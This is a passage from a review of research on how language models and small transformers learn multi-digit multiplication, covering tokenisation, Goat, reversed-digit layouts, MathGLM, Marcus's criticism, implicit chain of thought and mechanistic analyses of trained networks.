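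Tokenisation is a plausible explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the models also differed in their pre-training. Putting spaces between the digits, as Nye and colleagues did, would have helped by giving every model single-digit tokens. It would also have helped to train ChatGLM, a language model that already splits numbers into digits, on Goat's data. If it had failed, the tokeniser could not have been the whole explanation. Liu and Low left the ChatGLM experiment for future work.

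Grouping several digits into one token doesn't always prevent accurate arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* reports that the later Llama 3 8B base model, which groups digits this way, got 100% of a set of simple additions right without fine-tuning on arithmetic. Its groups are regular, unlike those of OPT or Pythia, and the sums were easier than 16-digit addition. Still, a model with enough suitable pre-training can evidently handle grouped digits, so differences in pre-training may also explain some of LLaMA's advantage.

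### Did Goat's training reveal the skill or teach it?

The fine-tuning needed only one pass through the data and a small set of added matrices, while pre-training used a vast amount of text. This is one reason to think that LLaMA already had much of the skill. But long multiplication is a short algorithm, so teaching it might take just as little training.

LLaMA's advantage over the other base models is weaker evidence because the tokenisers differed. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) offers another hint from a task unrelated to arithmetic, keeping track of which object is in which box. It studied the internal workings of LLaMA, Goat and a third model, fine-tuned on Goat's data without LoRA, as they did this task. Both fine-tuned models were significantly better at it than LLaMA, which the paper attributes to fine-tuning enhancing mechanisms LLaMA already had. This doesn't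 show that LLaMA had a mechanism for long multiplication.

Other evidence suggests that the training taught Goat to multiply. The training examples spelled out the whole method, and there were far more of them than a model should need if it already had the procedure but wasn't using it. The number of examples is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu and Low deliberately used more data than necessary and covered four operations at once. Goat's limited ability to extrapolate when adding also suggests teaching, but its multiplication was never tested for extrapolation.

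The most important gap is that Goat has no control starting from random weights. If a network with the same size and tokeniser had learned equally fast from Goat's examples without pre-training, there would be no reason to credit LLaMA with a latent skill. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) suggests that this could happen, at least in part. Its models were pre-trained on multiplication problems and learned quickly when every example included the steps.

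Most likely, LLaMA could already do some parts of long multiplication and the fine-tuning taught it to combine them. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* notes that language models can multiply single digits, and any of them can copy to some extent. Goat's data supplied a layout and a lot of practice at the larger steps, such as multiplying a long number by one digit. We don't know how much LLaMA needed each, because the results don't include its accuracy before fine-tuning.

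### Reversed digits

Several later fine-tunes changed the written steps to make each one easier. *RevOrder* (Shen, Shen and Zhu, 2024) made the model write the result of each step backwards, from the units up. In the usual order, the first digits of a result such as 4429 × 7 = 31003 depend on carries from the later ones, whereas in reverse the model only has to track one carry at a time.

One of their examples is 12 × 4567, where "r|" marks a reversed number:

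```
12 × 4567
= 12 × 4000 + 12 × 500 + 12 × 60 + 12 × 7
= r|00084 + r|0006 + r|027 + r|48
= r|00045 + r|408
= r|40845
= 54804
```

Shen and colleagues measure the difficulty of a step by how many digits the model needs for its next token that haven't been written out. They calculate that directly answering a product of two *n*-digit numbers requires at most 6*n*² + *n* such digits, or 100 when *n* is 4. Goat's steps reduce this maximum, but it still grows in proportion to *n* because the steps don't write out the carries in the additions and partial products. With reversed digits, the maximum is one. To test whether the measure tracks actual difficulty, they trained models of several sizes on 15-digit addition. Accuracy fell as the longest run of carries in a problem grew, and the larger models' advantage shrank on the longest runs.

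They then fine-tuned TinyLLaMA, a model with 1.1 billion weights, for three passes through 1.7 million equations. It got 100% on every multiplication test in Goat's results table, including the 4 × 8 problems on which Goat scored 88.1%. Half a million equations were enough for products of up to 5 × 5 digits and the other standard tests of that size. Shen and colleagues attribute Goat's lower scores to small errors in basic steps that build up over a calculation. That fits Goat's results, since Goat got 2% to 3% of long additions wrong even when they were separate problems.

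So a model less than a sixth the size of LLaMA-7B did better with an easier layout. This favours teaching over elicitation, at least for the layout. Ordinary text rarely contains sums written backwards, so TinyLLaMA must have learned the layout mainly from the examples. It could still have learned single-digit products and carrying in pre-training. The tests also stayed within the range of the training data (products of up to 8 × 8 digits and of 16 × 1 digits), so perfect scores don't show that the model would succeed on longer numbers.

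### One step at a time

Lai, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Executing Arithmetic*, went further and trained a model to do only one step per call. They based their method on the Turing machine, an abstract computer that looks up each action from its current state and the symbol it is reading. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the current state of the calculation and the next command as text, and returns the new state and the command after that. This output becomes the next input. Separate LoRA adapters handle different operations, and others translate between ordinary notation and the machine's.

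This system multiplies by repeated addition. For 89 × 2, the model keeps a counter and a running total. It adds 1 to the counter and 89 to the total, then repeats if the counter is still less than 2. Multiplying two long numbers this way would take thousands of rounds, so Lai and colleagues limited the second factor to 1 through 15, while the first had up to ten digits.

The model got 99.3% of these problems right. The same base model, fine-tuned with LoRA on direct answers, got 61.8%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the general-purpose version of the model, got 61.4% with no special training for this test. Fine-tuning on direct answers therefore seems to have added very little, as in Goat's ablation. These products are much easier than 5-digit by 5-digit ones, and GPT-4o got 97.7% of them right when answering directly.

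Lai and colleagues first trained the model on examples that each came with a long explanation of the machine, its states and its commands. They then removed the explanation and trained the model to continue without it. This is a direct way to store in the weights what a prompt would otherwise supply. Because the explanation contained the rules, the final model's success is evidence that it learned them in training, not that Llama already knew them. Across the seven operations, most errors came from converting numbers to and from the reversed notation rather than from the calculation. The model also tended to add or drop digits in numbers with a repeated pattern such as 999.

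### When the parts are learned but the whole fails

A small fine-tune on detailed steps can also leave accuracy low. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to multiply a number of four to six digits by a single digit. They first taught it the parts separately: the 100 single-digit products, adding a carry, picking out the *n*th digit of a number, and attaching a digit to the left of a number. Then they fine-tuned it on 1,800 complete worked multiplications. It reached 42.1% accuracy, compared with 13.5% for a model trained only on the complete multiplications.

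Before the last stage, the model's accuracy on the separate parts was 99% or higher. Multiplying a 5-digit number by one digit uses each of the four parts five times. If the model had kept the same accuracy on each part and its errors were independent, it would have solved about 91% of whole problems. Its much lower score suggests that 1,800 examples didn't teach it to combine the parts reliably. However, the 91% estimate leaves out some steps, such as comparing each result with 10, and the last stage of training may have made the model worse at the parts.

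The length of the working was another problem. For 5847 × 2, the model had to write several lines for each digit, and at first it often stopped before finishing. Ben Slama and Armetta added a program that prompted it to continue, up to ten times, which may also explain some of the gain. By contrast, Goat reached 99.7% on 16-digit numbers times one digit with no written steps, which shows that detailed steps can't replace enough training examples. Large training sets are common in this research. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), for instance, generated 100,000 problems for each size of multiplication, except where too few pairs were possible.

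Learning the parts first doesn't always help. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B became better at identifying several kinds of partial product after fine-tuning on 2-digit multiplication, but that training them on partial products first did not help them learn multiplication. In Ben Slama and Armetta's experiment, by contrast, the complete examples showed where each part belonged in the calculation. A model may need that information before it can make use of skill at the parts.

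## Arithmetic models trained on large datasets: MathGLM and small transformers

Goat had no control trained from random weights, so its success can't show how much arithmetic LLaMA had learned before fine-tuning. Other researchers have trained arithmetic models from random weights, but on different data.

### How Yang and colleagues trained MathGLM

In *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023) use the name MathGLM for two kinds of model, but only the arithmetic models can serve as a control. They trained these models, which have 10 million to 2 billion weights, "from scratch" on computer-generated calculations. They call this pre-training, but the training data included no ordinary text. The other MathGLM models solve Chinese word problems. The best of them started from GLM-10B, which had already been trained on a large body of text, so its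 results can't show what a network learns without prior knowledge.

The arithmetic training set had about 50 million records. Most were expressions with several operations, worked out one operation at a time, as in 6 × 5 × 4 = 30 × 4 = 120. Yang and colleagues call this a step-by-step strategy, but the steps are much larger than Goat's. In one example, the model reduces 9978 × 1335 × 2454 to 13320630 × 2454 and then to 32688826020, without writing a partial product or a carry. MathGLM therefore answers directly when a problem has only two whole numbers. It reads and writes numbers one digit at a time.

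The first phase of training used numbers of up to five digits. Yang and colleagues then added 50,000 records with numbers of 5 to 12 digits, equal to 0.1% of the original set, and trained the model for another 20,000 updates.

### MathGLM's accuracy

The model with 2 billion weights got at least 98.9% of addition and subtraction problems right at every length up to five digits, which fits the claim in the paper's abstract that it does multi-digit arithmetic "with almost 100% accuracy". It was less accurate at multiplication.

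| Digits in each number | 10 million weights | 100 million | 500 million | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 91.4% | 93.7% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 80.4% | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 55.6% | 59.6% | 89.9% |

In a separate test with 100 problems of each type, the largest model got 84% of whole-number products and 33% of decimal products right.

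Still, 89.9% is remarkable for direct answers to 5-digit problems, which are far too numerous to memorise. LLaMA-7B is larger and was pre-trained, but its accuracy on 4-digit products stayed at zero when Liu and Low fine-tuned it without written steps. Its failure may reflect too little training or the wrong mix of problems rather than a limit of the network. MathGLM's training set had fifty times as many records as Goat's, and most of MathGLM's records contained several operations.

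The 4-digit scores are weaker evidence of calculation, because MathGLM may have seen many of these problems in training. There are 81 million ordered pairs of 4-digit numbers, and 50 million records could include a large share of them, since a product can also appear as one step of a longer expression. But a network can see most of the problems and still not learn to solve them. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, which is similar in size to the largest MathGLM, on about nine-tenths of all pairs of up to four digits, and it still failed on 3-digit problems. MathGLM's data also included additions, subtractions and very easy problems such as 9 × 9, which may explain why it did better, but nobody has tested this directly.

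The smallest MathGLM model got 99.2% of 5-digit additions right but only 84% of 1-digit ones, a gap the larger models did not show. A model that had learned the column method would make fewer errors on short sums. If the program drew its whole numbers evenly from 1 to 10,000, about 90% of them had four digits, so the model may have been trained on few sums as small as 4 + 9.

Among models trained on the same 50 million records, accuracy on a mixed test of 9,592 expressions rose from 61.2% for the smallest to 93.0% for the largest. Yang and colleagues also trained models on sets of 1 to 25 million records. More data improved accuracy, especially for larger models.

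Removing the intermediate steps lowered the largest model's accuracy on the mixed test from 93.0% to 40.8%. Its answers were still within 1% of the true value 94.3% of the time, so it could usually estimate results it couldn't calculate exactly. When MathGLM wrote steps, its wrong answers usually had a mistake in only one step. For 3626 × 8919, it gave 32330294 instead of 32340294, getting only the fourth digit wrong.

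### Marcus's criticism

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Math is hard*, praises Yang and colleagues for running the right test but thinks the results contradict their title. He points out that the largest model's accuracy falls from 85.2% with 5-digit numbers to 67.7% with 8-digit numbers and 41.1% with 12-digit numbers, while a pocket calculator gets 100% at every length. He argues that the model generalises by similarity, so it does well on problems close to its training data but never acquires "a complete, abstract, reliable representation of what multiplication is". He compares this with how children learn verbs. In the early 1990s, he and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that children learn some irregular verbs by similarity but regular verbs by an abstract rule, which the neural networks of that time couldn't learn.

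Marcus treats these scores as multiplication scores, but the test mixed several operations. Correcting this barely strengthens the case for MathGLM, because the model also got one in ten 5-digit multiplications wrong.

A more serious problem for his argument is that a model with a general procedure and occasional errors would also do worse on longer numbers. Multiplying two 12-digit numbers takes 144 digit products, 5.76 times as many as for two 5-digit numbers. Starting from 85.2% at five digits, a constant error rate per digit product would give an accuracy of 66% at eight digits and 40% at twelve, very close to what Yang and colleagues measured. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the work in an addition grows only in proportion to the length of the numbers. If all the work in the test had grown that way, accuracy at twelve digits would still have been 68%. But the decline is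 too gradual to show, by itself, that the model was relying on similarity.

MathGLM also had to give each product directly, whereas a calculator can take more steps when the numbers are longer. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a transformer could learn a procedure if it were allowed to write out the steps. Marcus concludes that language models on their own "remain stuck". That looks too strong now that models in reasoning modes have multiplied 20-digit numbers, provided they did so without a calculator or code.

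A narrower reason networks may fail on longer numbers is that they rely too heavily on where digits appear in the text. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues argue this in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* and propose changing how the network encodes positions or how the problem is written.

These replies weaken Marcus's general conclusion more than his description of MathGLM. The results don't show that MathGLM learned a method that works at any length, and the smallest model's trouble with 1-digit sums is what we'd expect if it relied on similarity.

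### Reversed digits, more layers and easier examples

*Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* used much smaller networks and trained them only on multiplication, again with direct answers. The paper mentions no pre-trained weights, and its networks started with a high loss on every part of the task, so they almost certainly began from random weights.

A one-layer network learned to multiply a 5-digit number by a single digit. It got 85.3% of problems right when it wrote the answer in the usual order and 99.3% when it wrote the digits in reverse. But even with reversed digits, accuracy fell to 8.1% when the second number had two adjacent non-zero digits, and to zero when it had five.

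Problems such as 57257 × 70004 help explain the failure. The two partial products, one for the 7 and one for the 4, overlap in only two columns of the answer. On problems of this form, the network got those two digits right 34.4% and 42.5% of the time, and every other digit at least 96.2% of the time. It could multiply by one digit and put the result in the right place, but it couldn't reliably add partial products that overlapped.

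The researchers then tried reversing the answer, adding layers, and including more easy examples, in which the second number had only one non-zero digit. They tested the networks on a million new problems.

| Changes | Accuracy on 5-digit by 5-digit products |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Reversed digits | 0.0% |
| More easy examples | 0.0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers and reversed digits | 8.7% |
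| More layers and more easy examples | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

The last two rows seem to come from networks of different depths. With easy examples, reversing the digits raised the score from 64.9% to 99.6% with eight layers and from 79.1% to 99.9% with twelve.

The easy examples mattered even more. Networks trained directly on hard problems also did badly at multiplying by one digit, so they hadn't learned the basic steps. Too many easy examples also lowered accuracy, because the network had too little practice with hard ones. A score of zero after training on long multiplication can therefore mean the training set was badly chosen. This could partly explain why Bai and colleagues' networks failed at 4-digit products.

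The paper reports 2,000 training updates of 64 problems each, or 128,000 problems in all. If that includes the twelve-layer networks, a network with no prior knowledge learned 5-digit multiplication from about an eighth as many problems as Liu and Low used for Goat. The figure needs replication because it is very low for direct answers and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs.

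In the single-digit problems, the network first learned digit products without carries, then products that produce a carry, then how to add an incoming carry, and finally chains of carries. A teacher might introduce these skills in a similar order, but *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a study of small networks trained on addition and simple multiplication, describes their learning as "non-human" and shaped by the training data.

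The networks in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* wrote out their steps, but adding the partial products was their problem too. For 983 × 43, one network added six correct partial products and got 43992 instead of 42269. The best version got 11.2% of 1,000 multiplications right, although none was larger than 3 digits by 2 digits. The networks had first trained on Wikipedia text, so this doesn't test training from random weights. It shows that a network that writes out its steps can fail in the same place as one that answers directly if one of the steps is too large.

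### Addition from a thousand examples

The clearest tests of training on written steps from random weights are in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee et al., 2023), though they mostly concern addition. Lee and colleagues trained NanoGPT, a network with 10.6 million weights, to add numbers of up to three digits, and varied how the examples were written.

| Format | Examples needed for 100% accuracy | Tokens per example | Tokens in total |
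|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Not reached; just over 85% with 10,000 | 13 | 130,000 for 10,000 examples |
| Answer with digits reversed | More than 4,000 | 15 | More than 60,000 |
| Sum and carry for each column | 2,000 | 64 | 128,000 |
| Detailed steps | 1,000 | 281 | 281,000 |

Detailed steps required fewer examples but more text. Reversing the digits required the least text, so which format looks most efficient depends on whether efficiency is measured in examples or text.

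With reversed digits, NanoGPT went from being unable to add to adding perfectly as its training set grew from about 1,000 to 4,000 examples. Lee and colleagues compare this jump to filling in an addition table from a sample of its entries. Each entry is its row number plus its column number, so a simple algorithm can work out the rest once the sample is large enough. For 2-digit addition, the algorithm and NanoGPT both succeeded at around 1,500 examples. But NanoGPT could also add numbers that had never appeared in its training examples, which goes beyond filling in a table. The comparison also doesn't explain why multiplication is harder, since a multiplication table, where each entry is its row number times its column number, has an even simpler structure by this measure.

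Lee and colleagues tested multiplication only up to 2 digits by 2 digits. Training on detailed steps again worked much better than training on answers alone, but reversing the digits helped little. A network trained on 3,000 multiplications, apparently without steps, got 4.6% right. When they trained it on addition, subtraction, sines and square roots as well, its multiplication score rose to 14.3%. Training on other calculations can therefore help a network learn multiplication, and pre-training might help in a similar way.

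A network trained on written steps doesn't necessarily use them. When Lee and colleagues replaced the digits and carries in the steps with random ones and kept the final answers correct, NanoGPT needed more examples but eventually reached full accuracy, so it must have learned to add without relying on the steps. It struggled with numbers of a length missing from its training data, even when it had seen every other length. Lee and colleagues conclude that their models learned a mapping limited to the lengths they had seen instead of a flexible algorithm, which supports Marcus's description of such models.

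### What pre-training saves

Lee and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on addition, starting from either random or pre-trained weights, and the pre-trained version did better. They then fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3 on 1,000 examples of each operation. The table shows the largest, Davinci, and the smallest, Ada.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Answer only | Reversed digits | Sum and carry | Detailed steps |
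|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci, addition | 2% | 34% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| Ada, addition | 0.0% | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| Davinci, subtraction | 0.1% | 84.8% | 66.0% | 15.4% | 99.5% |
| Ada, subtraction | 0.0% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 81.5% |

When the training examples included detailed steps, the GPT-3 models Davinci and Ada learned addition almost perfectly from 1,000 examples, but so did NanoGPT, which started from random weights. Pre-training therefore did little or nothing to reduce the number of examples needed in that format. It probably reduced the number of passes through the data, because the GPT-3 models were trained on each example only four times, while NanoGPT normally trained for 5,000 updates.

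Davinci's subtraction scores look more like the result of an existing skill. It got 84.8% right after 1,000 examples that gave only the answer, while NanoGPT reached 80.0% with 10,000 examples, apparently in the same format. Davinci also did worse when the examples used reversed digits or listed each column's result and borrow, although these formats make the calculation easier in principle. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had to unlearn the usual way of writing subtraction, which would mean it already knew something about subtraction before this training.

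The scores before fine-tuning understate what GPT-3 could do, because Lee and colleagues gave it no solved examples in the prompt for this comparison. With solved examples, GPT-3 got 80.2% of 3-digit additions right in OpenAI's 2020 tests. Davinci's rise from 2% to 34% on answer-only addition therefore doesn't mean fine-tuning taught it to add.

So fast learning is better evidence that a model already had the skill when the training examples give only answers in a familiar format. When the examples spell out every step, as Goat's nearly do, even a randomly initialized network may learn quickly. This inference is based on results for addition and subtraction, and it may not hold for multiplication.

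*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* makes the stronger claim that language pre-training is an essential prerequisite. Its networks scored at most 2.0% across four operations when they had only ten updates on Wikipedia text before 5,000 updates on arithmetic. With 20,000 updates on text, the two more modern designs scored 33% and 36%. But NanoGPT learned addition without any text, so pre-training can't be essential in general. The networks with almost no text training failed largely because they didn't learn the markers that open and close the working, which more arithmetic training might have taught them. Multiplication accuracy was zero even after 20,000 updates on text, so the comparison doesn't show whether pre-training helps with multiplication. One of the modern designs also got worse with more text, falling from 33% after 20,000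 updates to 19% after 50,000.

None of these studies compares pre-trained and random weights on long multiplication with the same network, tokeniser and worked examples. Researchers could run that comparison for Goat by training LLaMA-7B on the same million problems from both starting points and recording how many problems each version needed to reach, say, 90% accuracy. They would have to train all the weights in both versions, because LoRA would leave most of the random network's weights random. If the two versions needed similar numbers of problems, Goat's success would not be evidence that LLaMA could already multiply. If the pre-trained version needed far fewer, its advantage might still come from a general ability to read digits and copy text. A third version, pre-trained on text with the arithmetic removed, would help separate those general abilities from knowledge of multiplication.

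## Training models to answer without written steps

A model that can do long multiplication in written steps may still fail when it must give the product immediately, because it then has to hold all the digit products and carries inside the network. Errors are most common in the middle digits, which depend on the most digit products.

*Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* breaks down accuracy by digit for a one-layer network that got no 5-digit by 5-digit product entirely right. The network always got the last digit right, and it got the first digit right 91.3% of the time. It got each of the four middle digits right about 10% of the time, no better than random guessing.

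Theory doesn't rule out multiplying numbers of a fixed length without written steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) cites a proof that transformers can express multiplication of numbers of any length if their internal arithmetic has unlimited precision, but not if the precision is fixed. The proof doesn't show whether training will produce the right weights for, say, 4-digit numbers.

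### Removing the steps a few at a time

Nye and colleagues had trained models to add using a scratchpad and then switched them to direct answers, but the scratchpad training brought no significant benefit. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) had more success with multiplication in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*. They call their approach implicit chain of thought because training uses written steps, but the model doesn't write them when tested.

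Deng and colleagues' first method used three networks. A teacher learned to write out the steps, and each of its layers produced a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A student learned to give the product from a selection of these states, with states for later tokens taken from deeper layers. An emulator then learned to predict the selected states from the question alone, so that the student no longer needed the teacher. Finally, they trained the emulator and the student together on the answers.

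All three networks were versions of GPT-2, pre-trained on ordinary text and fine-tuned on 808,000 problems of each size. A 12-layer model trained with the method got 97% of 4-digit by 4-digit products right but only 10% of 5-digit by 5-digit ones. A 24-layer model got 96% of the 5-digit products right. Deng and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough layers for the intermediate calculations.

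Six months later, a simpler method got the 12-layer version to 95% on 5-digit products, so too few layers can't have been the whole problem. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, used a single model that learned to write out the steps and then kept training while the steps disappeared from its examples. Their illustration is 12 × 34, with every number written backwards:

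```
21 × 43 = 84 + 063 = 804
21 × 43 =  4 + 063 = 804
21 × 43 =    + 063 = 804
21 × 43 =      063 = 804
21 × 43 =       63 = 804
21 × 43 =        3 = 804
21 × 43 =          = 804
```

The first line contains the partial products 48 and 360 and the answer, 408. Each later line has one token fewer at the start of the working, and by the last line the model has to answer directly. After *t* updates, the number of tokens removed is

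*s*(*t*) = ⌊Δ*t*/*T*⌋,

where *T* is the number of updates in one pass through the data and Δ is the number of tokens removed per pass. For multiplication, Δ was 8. With 32 examples per update, one token disappeared about every 3,150 updates. The working has 46 tokens for 4-digit numbers and 246 for 9-digit numbers, so removing it all took about six passes for the shorter problems and 31 for the longer ones.

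The table compares ways of training the 12-layer GPT-2, which has 117 million weights. The scores are exact match.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps, kept in the test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steps removed gradually | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Teacher, student and emulator | 97% | 10% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

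The practical aim of the research was speed, and at 9 × 9 digits the model that answered directly was eleven times as fast as the one that wrote out its steps. The model didn't manage to drop all the steps for 11-digit numbers, but a version that kept some of them got over 70% right and was four times as fast as writing out every step.

Success depended heavily on how Deng and colleagues removed the written working. On 7-digit problems, training failed when they removed 16 tokens per pass instead of 8, and removing tokens from the end was much worse than removing them from the start. They also had to reset part of the training algorithm after each removal, and occasionally remove extra tokens early to make the next stage less abrupt. Even then, in two runs on 9-digit problems that differed only in their random seed, the model learned to answer directly in one and failed in the other.

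Removing written steps faster can work on a simpler task. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses parity, the problem of telling whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Its schedule removes steps in geometrically growing or shrinking batches, so the number of stages grows only with the logarithm of the number of bits. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) also proves that a gradual schedule works for parity, but reports poor results on related tasks when the test problems differ from the training ones. Parity needs only one bit carried from step to step, so these proofs may not extend to multiplication.

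### The same network with and without the steps

GPT-2 may have learned some arithmetic in pre-training that could have helped in these experiments. Bai and colleagues ruled this out by starting from random weights. They used the smallest network in which gradual removal worked, with two layers and four attention heads per layer, and trained it on 80,800 products of two 4-digit numbers, about 0.1% of all such problems.

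With eight tokens of working removed per pass, the network finished learning after 13 passes and got 100% of 1,000 new problems right. An identical network trained only on the answers got about 1% right. Bai and colleagues call this answer-only training "standard fine-tuning", although the network had no earlier training. The network did just as badly on its own training problems, so it hadn't memorised them, and it didn't improve after 60 passes. A larger network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer also stayed at about 1%.

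To find which digits of the problem affected each digit of the answer, the researchers changed one input digit at random and measured the effect on the network's scores for the possible output digits. The successful network had the dependencies that multiplication requires, but in the failed one, the middle digits of the answer didn't depend properly on earlier digits of the problem.

The total of each column, meaning its column sum plus the incoming carry, determines both the digit and the next carry. A simple linear formula could estimate these totals much more accurately from the successful network's hidden states than from the failed network's. This shows that the successful network's hidden states contained information about the totals, but not that the network used it to answer.

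### Storing and fetching digit pairs

A transformer uses attention to bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In the successful network, each attention head in the first layer drew mainly on two digits at a time, one from each factor. The result stayed at the position where the network computed it, and heads in the second layer retrieved it later, when the answer required it.

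In 4429 × 1397, for example, the hundreds digit of the answer depends on 4 × 7, 2 × 9, 9 × 3 and the carry from the tens. The numbers are written backwards, so the network reads 1397 as 7, 9, 3, 1. When it reads the 7, it combines 4 with 7 and stores the result at that position. When it reads the 3, it combines 2 with 9 and 9 with 3. After writing the units digit of the answer, it combines the pairs for the tens column, 2 with 7 and 9 with 9. It then retrieves all of these results to write the hundreds digit. Spreading the work over many positions lets a network with only two layers do a calculation with many steps.

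When a head combines two digits, it forms a weighted average of their representations:

*αA*ᵢ + (1 − *α*)*B*ⱼ,

where *A*ᵢ and *B*ⱼ are lists of numbers that stand for the two digits and *α* is the share of attention on the first. Over all hundred pairs, these averages form what mathematicians call a Minkowski sum, the set made by adding every member of one set to every member of another. When Bai and colleagues plotted them, they saw clusters for one digit, each containing smaller clusters for the other digit in the same arrangement. An average of this kind identifies the pair but isn't yet their product, which later parts of the network have to work out.

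The network also represented single digits in a regular way. In a plot of its final hidden states, the even digits formed one pentagon and the odd digits a parallel one, with digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, at matching corners. This shape comes from describing each digit *n* with periodic functions such as cos(2π*n*/5) and (−1)ⁿ, which suit a task where only the last digit of a total matters. Six such functions explained 84% to 99% of the variation in the parts of the network that the researchers examined. They would explain only about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers, so this is good evidence of a pattern. The researchers also report a perfect fit with more functions, but that isn't good evidence because the full set can match any ten numbers exactly. The researchers saw no obvious pattern in the failed network.

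### Where training on answers gets stuck

Tracking the error on each digit showed how the standard training failed. The network quickly learned the units, the tens and the first digit of the answer, and later the hundreds, but it never learned the four digits in between. Once it had learned the others, almost all the remaining error came from these four, so they drove the changes to the weights, but the error stopped falling.

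Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a set of weights that no small change improves, though much better ones exist. A network that has only some of the dependencies for a middle digit may gain little from adding one more, so nothing steers training towards the full set. The network scored about 81% on individual digits, whereas getting four digits right and guessing the other four at random would give 55%. Either the network had partial information about the middle digits or the score included easier tokens, such as separators.

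If the missing dependencies were the problem, a hint about them should fix it. The researchers added a small component that had to estimate the total of each column from the output of two attention heads in the second layer. They then trained the network to minimise

*L* = *L*ₐ + *λ* × average of (*z*ₖ − *t*ₖ)²,

where *L*ₐ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, *t*ₖ is the true total for column *k*, *z*ₖ is the estimate, and *λ* sets how much the estimates count. With this auxiliary loss, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written steps. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards. It also stored and fetched digit pairs in much the same way as the other successful network, though one of its heads drew on all the necessary digits at once.

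This is strong evidence that the two-layer network was large enough to carry out the procedure, but the training had failed to find it. However, column totals are intermediate results, so the network still received more than the answers. The hint is also specific to multiplication, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

### Learning from answers alone

Their paper attributes the failure to the usual way of training language models, which is to predict each next token. That explanation is too broad, because other networks have learned long multiplication from answers alone. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from random weights on 300,000 problems with factors of one to five digits. In the ordinary format, it got 1% of 5-digit by 5-digit products right. They then added zeros to the front of shorter numbers, so that all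 the factors had the same length, and reversed the digits of the product. Reversing alone gave 2%, adding zeros alone gave 59%, and the two together gave 100%. Trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, the same kind of network got at least 99% right up to 12 × 12 digits and 84% at 15 × 15. These scores come from 100 problems per size.

Easy problems were essential to the training. In one comparison with factors of up to ten digits, Shen and colleagues varied how often a one-digit factor appeared while keeping the training set's size and format fixed.

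| Problems with a one-digit factor | Accuracy at 4 × 4 digits | Accuracy at 10 × 10 digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| About 4% | 100% | 0% |
| About 8% | 100% | 97% |

The networks in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* needed easy problems too. Problems with a one-digit factor let a network learn digit products and carries without also having to add overlapping partial products. Bai and colleagues' training set had no such problems, since every factor had four digits, and this could be why their network got stuck.

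Showing the network where the easy problem fits into the hard one helps even more. When Shen and colleagues replaced the second factor with its last digit in a third of the problems, without adding zeros, the network got 17% of 5-digit products right. When they instead left the second factor whole and used a different symbol to ask for the product with its last digit only, accuracy rose to 98%. The network had to learn what the new symbol meant and that it stood for the first stage of a full multiplication. Ben Slama and Armetta's Llama model, which had mastered the separate parts but couldn't combine them reliably, may have lacked this kind of connection between the parts and the full problem.

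Adding spaces between digits can be enough for a network to learn long multiplication. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained small networks from random weights on 4-digit by 4-digit products, with no written steps. One with 4.8 million weights got 89% right when a space token separated the digits and 1% when it didn't. Without spaces, the networks never learned the middle columns, as in Bai and colleagues' experiment. The extra tokens contain no information about multiplication, but they give the network more positions at which to compute and store results. For two of the middle columns, the successful networks first assembled the carry at a neighbouring position. The researchers transferred internal states between problems and found that the stored carry affected the answer. This is better evidence that the networks use the carry than a linear formula can give. Most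 of the remaining wrong digits were off by one.

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* tested a method between written steps and direct answers, replacing each digit-by-digit step with a single token that stored the result in a form people can't read. Accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary written steps, so a model can benefit from having somewhere to store intermediate results even when it doesn't write them as digits.

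*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* argues that long-range dependencies aren't part of multiplication itself but arise from writing the numbers in a line and processing them with a transformer. Its alternative method arranges the digits of two binary numbers in a grid and repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours. A network with 321 weights learned the update rule from numbers of two to six bits, then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers correctly in all 50 problems tested. However, the grid already contained every digit product before the network started, and the training supplied the correct result of each update. The result shows that the difficulty depends on how the numbers are represented, but a language model normally receives them in a line, so it still has to bring distant digits together.

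### Why the amount of training is an incomplete measure

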